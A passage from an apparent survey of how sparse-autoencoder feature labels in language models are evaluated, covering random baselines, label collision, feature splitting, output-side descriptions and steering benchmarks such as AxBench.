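The close match comes mainly from the soft-frozen version, which is the least random of the three. Its cosine limit of 0.8 leaves room for a learned component 0.6 times as long as the whole direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a direction can move a long way toward something meaningful and stay within the limit. One defence of the limit is that Korznikov and colleagues also use a similarity of 0.8 in a separate experiment, to illustrate how few known features an SAE has recovered.

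For input-side labels, the encoder matters more than the decoder because it determines when a feature fires. Both decoder baselines have a trained encoder, so their labels may well describe patterns that the SAE learned. Only the frozen-encoder baseline makes the firing pattern random. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, where a chance score is 0.5. That share is much lower than for a trained SAE, but still high enough to show that a score of 0.7 for a single feature is weak evidence that the SAE learned anything in training.

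The causal test needs a similar adjustment. It takes a fact such as "Paris is in France" and replaces feature values so that the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. An edit that does nothing would score 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.57 to 0.62 and the frozen encoder's 0.63 are modest improvements on that. The trained SAE scored about 0.72 to 0.74. The edit also uses a whole set of features, which the experimenters select by training, so it does not test any single label.

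Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs". They propose running the restricted versions alongside any new SAE to see how far it outperforms them. For a claim about labels, the frozen encoder is the most informative comparison. A randomised copy of the network would add a check that the frozen encoder cannot provide.

### A score that separates trained from untrained

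Some scores remain informative when compared with random baselines. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built pairs of images that differ in one respect to test SAEs for two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. In one set of pairs, an image editor changes a single attribute of a bird, such as making a solid belly striped. In the other, it removes one kind of object from an everyday scene. The researchers found the features that best match each attribute in images annotated by people, then checked whether those features respond to the edit.

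The score, called TAPAScore, is the average change for the attribute that the edit adds minus the average change for the one it removes:

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Suppose an edit turns solid bellies into striped ones in 100 images. The features matched to "striped" switch on in 60 images and off in 5, so Δ_add is 0.55. The features matched to "solid" switch off in 50 and on in 5, so Δ_rem is −0.45. The score is 0.55 + 0.45 = 1.00. Features that do not change with the edit, or that switch on and off at random, score about 0.

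TAPAScore dropped to near zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, on both the bird and the scene images. Several established measures did not reliably distinguish these two controls from trained SAEs. One barely changed, one failed on the birds but not on the scenes, and one was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

The initial matching of features to attributes was also worse for untrained SAEs, but the edits help expose a weakness in it. A larger dictionary offers more chances of a lucky match, so even untrained SAEs match better as they grow. For one SAE design on the bird images, the matches kept improving up to 2,048 features, even after correcting for luck, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply.

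The method works because an edit separates things that usually occur together. If the texts that activate a feature labelled "coffee" all describe breakfast, replacing the coffee with tea and leaving the rest unchanged would show whether the feature responds to coffee or to breakfast.

Klotz and colleagues intervene on the image rather than the feature, so their score supports a claim about what makes a feature fire, not about what the feature does. Their comparison also differs from the one with random transformers, because they used trained vision models and left only the SAE untrained. An equivalent test for text might not separate trained from random transformers, since a random network's feature for the word "coffee" would also switch off when the word changed to "tea". The method also takes a lot of human work, because it needs attributes annotated by people, and the team checked the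 edited images by hand.

### Agreement between models and people

All of the label scores for language models above depend on a model's judgement, so it matters whether people would judge the same way. In *C²R*, a paper on a new way of training SAEs, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three people act as both explainer and scorer for 30 Gemma features. For each feature, each person read the activating texts, wrote a description, and predicted whether the feature would fire on 15 new texts. On average, a person's 450 predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time.

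For individual features, the three people's scores agreed less well with the model's, with correlations of 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86. With 15 texts per feature, a single different answer moves a score by 0.067, which is enough to change how features rank when most scores are high. The choice of model mattered little for comparing SAE designs. When Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, the average score for each design changed by less than 0.01, and the two models' scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94.

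This is good evidence that a model can replace a person in this task, but the study's figures suggest it is poor evidence that either has understood the feature. GPT-5-mini's average accuracy was about 92% for the two kinds of SAE from which the 30 features came. If those features were typical, it was wrong on about 36 of the 450 texts. Each person disagreed with it on only about 12. Because the question was yes-or-no, a person who agreed with a wrong answer was also wrong, so each person must have shared at least 24 or so of the model's mistakes.

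People and models are likely to share such mistakes because they see the same examples, which can mislead both in the same way. In the breakfast case, both may settle on the wrong label and agree on every test text. Revealing the error would take a different text, such as one about coffee at midnight, rather than more judges.

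## Whether a label fits one feature and all of its activity

A label can predict activations well and still be a poor name for its feature, because it also fits other features or covers only part of what this one responds to. Four failures are easy to confuse:

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several meanings | One feature fires on different things | A Llama 3.1 feature fires on exposure to hazards and on exposure in photography |
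| Shared label | One label fits many features | People gave 101 features the label "plural nouns" |
| Splitting | Several features divide one concept | One "San Francisco" feature becomes eleven in a larger dictionary |
| Absorption | A feature has arbitrary exceptions, which another feature covers | A Gemma feature fires on words that begin with "sta", but apparently not on "state" |

A feature with several meanings needs more than one description, as some neurons do. The reverse problem occurs when 101 features share one label, which may be true of all of them. Feature splitting and absorption are properties of the dictionary, so rewording a label can't remove them.

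Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, cite an example of splitting from Anthropic's work. A dictionary of one million features had one feature for San Francisco, a dictionary of four million had two, and a dictionary of 34 million had eleven. This splitting need not be a fault. If each of the eleven features tracks a recognisable part of the subject, the larger dictionary only makes finer distinctions.

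In what Chanin and colleagues call absorption, the boundary between the two features doesn't correspond to any concept. Someone who uses the "sta" feature to find words that begin with "sta" will miss "state" and have no reason to suspect it. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude from both splitting and absorption that information can be present even when the feature for it is inactive.

### How far a shared label narrows the search

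McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted repeated labels for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Marks and colleagues had written the labels by hand for the Sparse Feature Circuits project. There were 235 distinct labels, and 593 features (82.1%) shared a label with at least one other feature.

McCann calls this descriptive collision and measures it in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer that halves the number of candidates, so picking out one of eight features takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If n features share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one. Suppose eight features have four labels, in groups of 4, 2, 1 and 1:

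| Label | Features | Bits still needed | Weighted by share of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plural nouns" | 4 | 2 | 4/8 × 2 = 1.00 |
| "She" | 2 | 1 | 2/8 × 1 = 0.25 |
| "Past tense" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "JSON" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On average 1.25 bits are still missing, so the labels supply 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 of the 3 bits. With N features and nₐ of them under label a, the general formula is

bits supplied = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

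Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and the labels provide 6.65 of them, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits amount to a choice among about seven features, since 2^2.85 ≈ 7.2. McCann also reports an average of 3.07 features per label, but this average gives "plural nouns" the same weight as a label with a single feature. A feature picked at random belongs, on average, to a group of more than 20 with the same label.

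McCann gives 470 Gemma features, 277 Pythia features and one duplicate, which would leave 746 features, but the corpus has 722. The unexplained difference of 24 is too small to change the overall findings.

### Whether machine-written labels collide as much

McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often as human-written ones, because explainers are given fewer examples than the human experts were and write in a narrower style. The paper does not test this, and the human corpus may not be a reliable guide to machine-written labels.

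The choice of features probably raises the collision rate. Marks and colleagues look for circuits, the sets of features that affect a particular task, so their features are unlikely to be a random sample. The fifteen most common labels all concern grammatical number, gender or pronouns, and cover 45% of the corpus. Tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject would produce this pattern. EleutherAI labelled the features in the project's circuit for classifying biographies, and found that many in the early layers fire on pronouns or gendered names. McCann reports that the labels supply 80.9% of the possible bits for Pythia and 61.8% for Gemma, and attributes the gap largely to the Gemma features having more similar subjects.

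But sampling also misses some features that share a label. Adding the rest of a dictionary can only add to a group of features with the same label, so 101 is the minimum number of features labeled "plural nouns".

The corpus also mixes two models and many layers, and 60 of the 106 repeated labels appear in more than one layer. Recording the model and layer distinguishes features that share a label but are in different layers. Some collisions remain, since all ten features labeled "she" come from a single layer and component.

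Ronge and colleagues provide a useful comparison with machine-written labels, although they collected them for another purpose. They list all 157 features, across 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, that a language model gave a label containing the word "coffee". Only 38 of these features share their exact label with another, and McCann's formula gives 6.96 of 7.29 bits, or 95%. No two features in the same layer have the same label, so layer and label together identify every feature on the list.

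By this count the machine-written labels look much better than the human ones, but the count only compares strings. Layer 18 has five coffee features, with labels such as "references to coffee and coffee-related experiences" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to suit each label, such as "First sip" and "Espresso diplomacy", and measured how strongly each feature fired on them. If the labels distinguished the features, each set of terms should have activated its own feature most. Two of the five sets did, compared with the one expected by chance.

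The test was harsh, because its terms were short phrases without context and some features need a surrounding sentence. It still shows how counting identical labels can miss a collision, because a language model may word two labels differently without describing any difference a reader could use.

### Scoring a label against similar features

A better test checks the label against the features it might be confused with, so that its exact wording matters less. EleutherAI tried this in 2024, taking counterexamples from features with similar directions. It left the results in an appendix because the method did not fully account for features that fire together. McCann's version, discrimination scoring, addresses this by using only texts on which one of the two features fires:

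1. Find the features whose activity overlaps most with that of the labelled feature. The measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of texts on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires.
2. For each of these neighbours, pair a text that activates only the labelled feature with a text that activates only the neighbour.
3. Show a judge the label and each text, and ask for the probability that the feature fires.
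4. Count the share of pairs in which the labelled feature's text gets the higher probability.

Suppose a coffee feature has a tea feature as its neighbour. Given the label "coffee", a good judge picks the coffee text every time, so the score is 1. The label "drinks" fits both texts equally well, so the judge picks at random and the score is about 0.5.

The procedure requires 64 judgements for eight neighbours with four pairs each, fewer than the 200 texts that Paulo and colleagues used for detection. McCann has not yet run it on real features, and some details need attention. The formula counts a pair only if the right text gets a strictly higher probability, so a judge that rates both texts equally would give "drinks" a score of 0. Counting ties as half would give the intended 0.5.

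Two features that always fire together are harder to tell apart, because no text activates only one of them. McCann proves that ordinary detection gives two such features the same score if they share a label. Discrimination scoring can't compare them either, so only their location or effects can distinguish them.

McCann also proposes a cheaper correction that needs no judge: dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This is unfair to a true label. Suppose "plural nouns" correctly describes a feature and scores 0.95 on detection:

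| Label | Detection score | Features with this label | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plural nouns" | 0.95 | 101 | 0.009 |
| "Nouns in the plural" | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| A mostly wrong label that no other feature has | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |

The adjusted score divides the detection score by the group size. The wrong label gets a higher adjusted score than the true one, and a paraphrase that adds no information restores the full score. The adjusted score also falls whenever someone labels more features, even though the original feature hasn't changed. McCann describes this correction as the weaker of the two and accepts that some repetition may be real, for example if a model represents the same concept in several layers. Reporting the detection score and the group size separately would give readers more information.

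### A split that neither label reveals

Two features can also each have an accurate label even though the boundary between them makes no sense. Kim and colleagues call this incoherent splitting, an extension of absorption. Their tool, DECODE, helps people find such pairs by showing the texts that activate two features with similar directions, one set above the other.

One expert compared features 13143 and 13256 of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The first fired on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the second only on "state". The expert concluded that the first feature covered every word beginning with "sta" except "state", and marked the pair as an incoherent split, although each feature's label was faithful when read alone.

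Testing on random inactive texts misses this failure, as it misses broad labels, because few of those texts contain "state". If a tester uses only "state" texts as the inactive examples, the label "words beginning with 'sta'" wrongly fits all of them, and its balanced accuracy falls to 0.5.

The label could state the exception, as in "words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'". The label would then be accurate, but ablating the feature to remove all "sta" words would still leave "state" untouched.

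The evidence for this pair is weak. DECODE showed the expert eight texts per feature, and eight texts without "state" do not prove that the first feature never fires on that word. Running the word through the model would show whether it does. Another of the three experts asked for a way to enter a text and see whether a feature fires.

The frequency of such splits is also uncertain. Each expert judged between 59 and 79 pairs, and a classifier extended the judgements to the whole dictionary of 16,384 features. The final counts were 57, 18 and 42 features, each below 0.4% of the dictionary. But DECODE by default treats features as properly separated if their directions have a cosine similarity below 0.40, so nobody inspected those. One of Kim and colleagues also judged 233 features with help from a language model, to build a reference set. The experts' sessions found only 23% to 44% of the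 incoherent splits in this set. The set reflects one person's reading of the categories, but the comparison suggests that the final counts are too low.

### A coffee feature that fires on coffins

Ronge and colleagues tried to replicate Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet results in Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs. They succeeded with their main example, feature 9463 of layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they steered with it at a strength of 2, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

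Feature 30028 of layer 29 has a similar label, "references to coffee", but it fires on the token "coff". The tokenizer treats "coffee" as one token, and the feature stayed inactive on an ordinary passage about coffee. It fired on "coffeeshop" and "coffin", both of which contain the "coff" token.

Steering can support either reading of this feature:

| Prompt | Strength | Without steering | With steering |
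|---|---|---|---|
| People at a funeral lower an object | −20 | "coffin" | "casket" |
| "My favorite drink is" | 5 | Margarita | Margarita |
| "My favorite drink is" | 10 | Margarita | Coffee |

After negative steering, the model still described a burial but avoided the word "coffin", which fits a feature for the spelling "coff". Positive steering on the drink prompt produced "coffee", as expected from the label. An experimenter who tried only that prompt would have wrongly accepted the label, because coffee is also the most likely drink that starts with "coff".

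The steering evidence is weaker than the activation evidence. Ronge and colleagues show only one sampled continuation per setting and no random feature as a control, and an edit of strength −20 in any direction might replace "coffin" with a synonym. But a second feature strengthens their interpretation. Its label is about the word "Morocco", but it also fires on "morsel" and "morals". Positive steering changed Algeria to Morocco on a geography prompt. On the prompt "My day starts", it made the model repeat "morning" without mentioning Morocco.

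Language models can detect such patterns when writing labels. Another feature on the Llama list, in layer 1, is labeled "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins". *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a feature that fires most strongly on "forever" in varied contexts. Its Neuronpedia label, "lasting, enduring, eternal states", describes a meaning where a single word would do.

Three features in the Llama study have exactly the label "references to coffee", and they behaved differently when Ronge and colleagues steered the drink prompt with each:

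| Feature | Strength 5 | Strength 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, 25623 | Mostly the word "coffee", repeated | Disconnected words about coffee and breakfast |
| Layer 19, 12587 | Fluent text about coffee | Mostly fluent text about "a cup of black" |
| Layer 29, 30028 | Margarita, as without steering | Fluent text about coffee |

Ronge and colleagues conclude that descriptions are an unreliable guide to behaviour. Their activation tests support this, but their steering comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. They observed that steering in early layers tends to make the output chaotic and steering in late layers has little effect, so three features with the same meaning could also produce different results at the same strength if they were in different layers. The strengths are also hard to compare because the main text describes a multiple of the feature's existing activation, while the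 appendix describes a multiple of its direction. These are different edits, and the first would do nothing on a prompt where the feature is inactive.

### One word or several meanings

It is often unclear whether a feature has several meanings or just a bad label. Feature 14711 of layer 18 in Llama has the label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It fires on exposure to loud noise, exposure to new ideas and photographic exposure. With the feature at a strength of −10, the model stopped using the word "exposure" in a text about cameras and wrote about the "way a picture looks" instead.

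This feature has at least three meanings if they are counted by topic, but only one if its label is "the word 'exposure'", and the steering result fits that label better. A single label doesn't work for every feature. For example, no short phrase covers the first section's polysemantic neuron, which fires on both HTTP requests and Korean text.

Some newer methods therefore write more than one description. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has an agent propose several explanations for each feature and test them. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) divides a label into components and refines it repeatedly. A format with several parts suits features that have several meanings, but it could hide a simple rule. For feature 14711, a list of hazards, ideas and photography would be longer and less accurate than the single word.

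A feature's activity can depend on context as much as on the word itself. Another layer-18 feature is labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", but it doesn't fire on "coffee" alone. It fires after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison". The label would still score highly on a test made up of sentences about people drinking wine and coffee.

### Finding texts that break a label

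Ma and colleagues argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and they test labels on inactive sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Testing the label "the word 'stop'" on an inactive sentence such as "The bus will stop here" shows that the label is too broad.

The method differs from discrimination scoring in where it looks for difficult texts. Ma and colleagues start from similar sentences, so they can find that a label is too broad even if no other feature fires on those sentences. McCann starts from similar features and can therefore find that a label also fits its feature's neighbours. The "state" texts from the Gemma pair would be hard negatives under both methods. Lamsiyah and colleagues reserve their strongest grade of evidence for feature descriptions that pass tests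 with hard negatives and counterexamples and also distinguish the feature from similar ones.

Another check, generation scoring, measures how strongly a feature activates on texts that a language model writes from its label. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can catch a label that is too broad. Neuronpedia describes one Gemma 2 9B feature as responding to "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text written from that label, about an HTML button, gave an activation of 0. The paper's own label named the programming language Dart and several of its components, and a text written from it reached 135.54, well above the feature's listed maximum of 80.589.

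Such a test can favour labels that are too narrow. He and colleagues trained their explainer to prefer labels whose texts produce the highest single activation. A label that describes only the kind of text that activates the feature most strongly can score highest, even if the feature also activates on many other kinds of text.

People are most tempted to use a broad label when it names an ability. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, examine features that researchers chose because they are more active on reasoning than on other text. They argue that such features may respond to cues that usually accompany reasoning. They test this by inserting tokens into texts and using a language model to look for counterexamples. If a feature labeled "reasoning" fires when someone adds "therefore" and "wait" to a recipe, a label that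 names those words would be safer.

Sometimes a feature's activation frequency is enough to refute its label. Ronge and colleagues found a Llama feature that Neuronpedia describes as "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts". It is active on 96.67% of tokens, most of which cannot be about climate change. The label may describe some of the feature's strongest activations, but it leaves out nearly all of its other activity. Neuronpedia publishes activation frequencies for its features, so readers can check this without running the model.

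## Whether a label says what the feature does to the output

A label can correctly describe all of a feature's activations, without also describing any other feature's, and still mislead someone who wants to steer with the feature. The label describes text the model has already read, but steering changes what the model writes next. An SAE feature's effect can differ from what activates it because its encoder weights control when it activates, while its decoder direction controls its effect.

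### A feature that fires on "primary" and promotes "school"

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give an example from layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model. Feature 9508 fires on the word "primary". They amplified it while the model continued the words "She saw a":

- At low strength, the model wrote about a woman in the distance, as it would have done anyway.
- At medium strength, it wrote about a teacher who was teaching the woman's son.
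- At high strength, it repeated "school", with an occasional "primary school".

The likely reason is that the edit writes into the residual stream roughly what the word "primary" would have put there. The later layers then continue as if that word had just appeared, and "school" often follows it. The label "the word 'primary'" correctly describes when the feature fires, but someone using it to steer the model would wrongly expect the output to be "primary" rather than "school".

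Feature 8827 in layer 22 shows the opposite pattern. The tokens that activate it most strongly include none of the hair-related words that its direction favours, but steering with it produced the text "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers".

Arad and colleagues measure the two roles with two scores. Both start from the 20 vocabulary tokens that the feature's direction favours most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are on this list. The output score comes from amplifying the feature once, after the neutral words "In my experience,", and finding the listed token that now ranks highest. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, the score is

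(1 − r/V) × p

minus the same quantity without the edit. The hair feature scores 0.81 and the "primary" feature 0.000005.

Among 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, those in the first half of the network had high input scores and output scores close to zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and few features scored high on both. A low output score may mean that the feature does very little, or that it promotes words that are not on its list, as the "primary" feature does with "school".

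### The first systematic test

The first systematic comparison of labels with effects was *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). It tested the labels for GPT-2 XL neurons that Bills and colleagues had produced with GPT-4, using an observational mode and an intervention mode.

In the observational mode, a label means that the neuron fires on every text that fits the label and on no others. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit, which went into test sentences. A second set contained sentences on which the neuron had fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the words that activated it fit the label.

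The neurons fired on 64% of the texts that fit their labels (precision), and the labels covered 50% of the texts on which the neurons fired (recall). This gives an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire on a sentence about Thursday. Within this high-scoring group, the simulation score had a correlation of only −0.1 with F1, so it did not help identify the better labels.

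The intervention mode tests whether a neuron carries the concept to the model's answer. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. The experimenter then patches in the neuron's activation from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

Huang and colleagues wrote two tasks of this kind for each of four concepts: numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. They swapped between 1% and 100% of a layer's neurons at a time, choosing them in three ways:

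- by how well GPT-4's labels tied them to the concept
- by how well their activations tracked the concept on the test inputs
- at random

Neurons chosen by label changed the answers about as often as random ones. Number neurons chosen this way did better than random, but far worse than neurons chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked a concept best accounted for 80% of the layer's effect, so suitable neurons existed there, but choosing by label missed them. The comparison somewhat favors the activation method, which could use the test inputs themselves. No single neuron changed the answer on any task, so the labels were not the only problem.

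These figures are dated, since they concern individual neurons of a 2019 model and the first large labelling pipeline. Later work applied the same two-part test to SAE features.

### Labels written from the output side

If labels written from activating texts miss a feature's effect on the output, an obvious remedy is to show the explainer that effect. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) proposed two ways to do this that need little compute in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*.

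**Vocabulary projection** reads the effect from the weights. The model turns its final residual vector into logits by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token. Applying the same step to a feature's direction v gives one score per token:

w = W_U × LayerNorm(v)

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), and ignore the normalisation. If the row for "war" is (1, 2), its score is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. A row of (2, −1) for "profit" gives 0.4, and a row of (−1, −1) for "peace" gives −1.4. So the feature promotes "war" and suppresses "peace". The explainer receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a label.

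**Token change** measures a feature's effect on the output by intervening on the feature. The model is run on 32 random excerpts of 32 tokens each, once normally and once with the feature clamped to a high value. The explainer receives the 20 tokens whose logits rose most on average and the 20 whose logits fell most.

Vocabulary projection skips all the layers between the feature and the output. For the "primary" feature, its top tokens are variants of "primary" and don't include "school". Token change runs the later layers, so it can detect such indirect effects. As expected, labels from vocabulary projection predicted effects worse in early layers than in late ones.

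Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each label two tests:

- **Input test.** Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first five have the higher average activation.
- **Output test.** The model continues three open-ended prompts at four strengths with the feature amplified, which gives 12 texts. It does the same for two random features. GPT-4o mini reads the label and picks the set of texts that matches. A guess is right a third of the time.

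They chose the strengths by KL divergence, so that the three sets differ from normal text by similar amounts. The tests covered more than 12,000 features and neurons in four models. The table gives the output test results for SAE features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. The last column estimates how often the judge recognised the right set, assuming it guessed at random otherwise.

| Label written from | Right choices | Estimated recognition |
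|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 49.2% | 24% |
| Vocabulary projection | 56.5% | 35% |
| Token change | 54.9% | 32% |

Output-side labels do better, but even they seem to identify only about a third of the features. The test is also fairly easy for them, because strong steering makes the model repeat the words the feature promotes, and the labels are written from a list of those words. A broad label can also pass because the alternatives are random features, just as it can pass in detection when the other texts are random.

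Labels written from activating texts usually did better on the input test, though sometimes only slightly. For the same Gemma features, a label written from both kinds of output evidence passed 53.1% of the time, 3.5 percentage points less than one written from activating texts. The small gap matters because vocabulary projection takes only one matrix multiplication and requires no corpus.

When the explainer saw activating texts together with either kind of output evidence, about 67% of labels passed the input test, roughly ten percentage points more than with activating texts alone. Combinations of all three methods beat each single method on both tests in nearly every setting. The exception was the input test on Llama neurons, where labels from the research group Transluce did best. Transluce had generated several candidate labels per neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score.

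Part of the gain may come from length. Gur-Arieh et al. suggest that a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include at least one activating word. Joining the finished labels end to end did best on the output test, while giving the raw evidence to one explainer generally did better on the input test. He et al. still used this pair of tests in 2026 for their own labelling method.

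The two kinds of label sometimes explain a feature only when read together. One feature fires mainly on sentences about business and finance and promotes words about war. Neither half is a good description, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two labels by hand for 100 Gemma features whose labels had passed both tests:

| Relation between the labels | Share |
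|---|---|
| They describe much the same thing | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output-side label is a broader version | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

Output evidence also helped activate features that Neuronpedia lists as dead because no text in its sample activates them. Prompts built from the tokens each feature promotes and suppresses activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features tested, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of the start marker and one token. This shows that these features can fire, but not that they do so in ordinary text.

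### An effect that changes with strength

A label for what a feature does to the output may hold at only some steering strengths. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied feature 3997 in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The texts on which it is most active suggest the label "AI self-disclaimer plus human comparison", for passages in which the model says it is only an AI.

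Without steering, 97.2% of answers to three introspective questions contained such a disclaimer. Subtracting 200 times the feature's direction, a vector about a quarter as long as a typical residual vector, reduced this to 61.1%, while the share of answers written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text stayed fluent and almost as varied as before, but its variety collapsed at a strength of −400.

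The label "Disclaimers" describes what the edit removes but not what replaces it. The finding rests on 36 answers per setting, and nobody knows how common such switches are. A registered screen of 50 features in a Qwen model found no other switch to coherent text, partly because edit strengths that changed the style also damaged the text.

### Reading a feature's job from its weights

Some features may have no effect that a list of words can describe. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, extend the weight-based approach to cover these. They multiply a feature's weights by those of the parts of the model that it reads from or writes to:

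| Feature weights | Model weights | What the product shows |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Token embeddings | Which input tokens tend to switch the feature on |
| Decoder | Unembedding | Which output tokens it promotes, as in vocabulary projection |
| Decoder | Queries of the next layer's attention heads | How it changes what its position looks for |
| Decoder | Keys of the same heads | How it changes the attention its position attracts |

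The last two rows are new compared with a list of promoted words. If qᵢ is feature i's contribution to a head's query and kⱼ is feature j's contribution to its key, then the head's score for the pair is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of these vectors. A feature might make one position look for the subject of a sentence without promoting any particular word.

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings and stand out clearly from the rest. On average, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B qualified by the output-token reading, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. These percentages depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, so features that didn't qualify may still have a meaning. Lists like "trust, trusted, distrust" also meet the spelling criterion more easily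 than lists like "war, army, invasion".

In Llama 3.1 8B, the output-token reading identified almost no semantic features in early layers but more than half in the last. The input-token reading showed the reverse. Llama uses one matrix to read tokens in and another to score them at the end, whereas Gemma uses the same matrix for both. An early Llama feature can therefore look meaningless in vocabulary projection even though it clearly responds to a particular word in the input.

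Liu and Deng checked the readings by ablation. They removed each semantic feature on the text that activated it most and measured the change in the logit of its top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic features with directions of the same length. Removing a feature that the weights tied to attention changed the predicted attention pattern more than removing a matched feature did, by a median ratio of at least 43 for features that affect where a position attends and at least 9 for features that affect how much attention a position receives.

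The weights thus provide a specific prediction about a feature's effect and a way to find features that direct attention, neither of which activating texts provide. The ablations used the texts that activate the features most strongly, where effects should be largest. The method also covers only the next layer's attention and the final output, so it can miss a feature that works through a later MLP.

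### AxBench

Steering is the most demanding practical use of a label, because the user chooses a feature by its label and expects the model to write about that topic. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE steering with other ways of controlling a model. It uses Neuronpedia's feature labels as concepts, with 500 for each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The SAE method has to make the model produce the labelled concept by adding the feature's direction.

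A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
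| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

The difference method could learn from 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. LoRA trained on only the 72 with the concept, and the SAE method had only the label. To make the comparison fairer, Wu and colleagues also used the examples to find the SAE feature that best detected each concept. This raised the detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157, so features that were better at detecting a concept were no better at producing it. *AXBENCH* attributes the poor result at least partly to Neuronpedia's labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas.

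### The partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, present their work as a "partial rebuttal". Instead of having a language model write labels, they used tags that people had attached to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". Their procedure for Gemma 2 9B was:

1. Measure the share of tokens in each post on which a feature fires.
2. Find the tag that this share predicts best, using a version of F1 that allows for how common each tag is.
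3. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

On several forums, steering with these features scored about the same as AxBench's figure for LoRA, but lower than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the procedure on one layer and seven forums, and used the second layer and the other four forums to check it.

LoRA's matching score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the new tags were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen answer that easier tags alone would not explain why the gap between steering and prompting in the concept rating mostly closed.

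Jørgensen and Hansen could also choose their concepts, because they kept only the best matches between any feature and any common tag. AxBench instead requires a feature for each of 500 given concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen show that some SAE features steer well and that labelled data can be used to find them, but someone who needs to steer toward a particular topic may still find no suitable feature. Their procedure also failed to steer a Llama 3.1 model well.

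Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but *AxBench* reports choosing the best strength for each concept. A shared strength therefore does not explain the earlier result.

### Wrong labels or weak features

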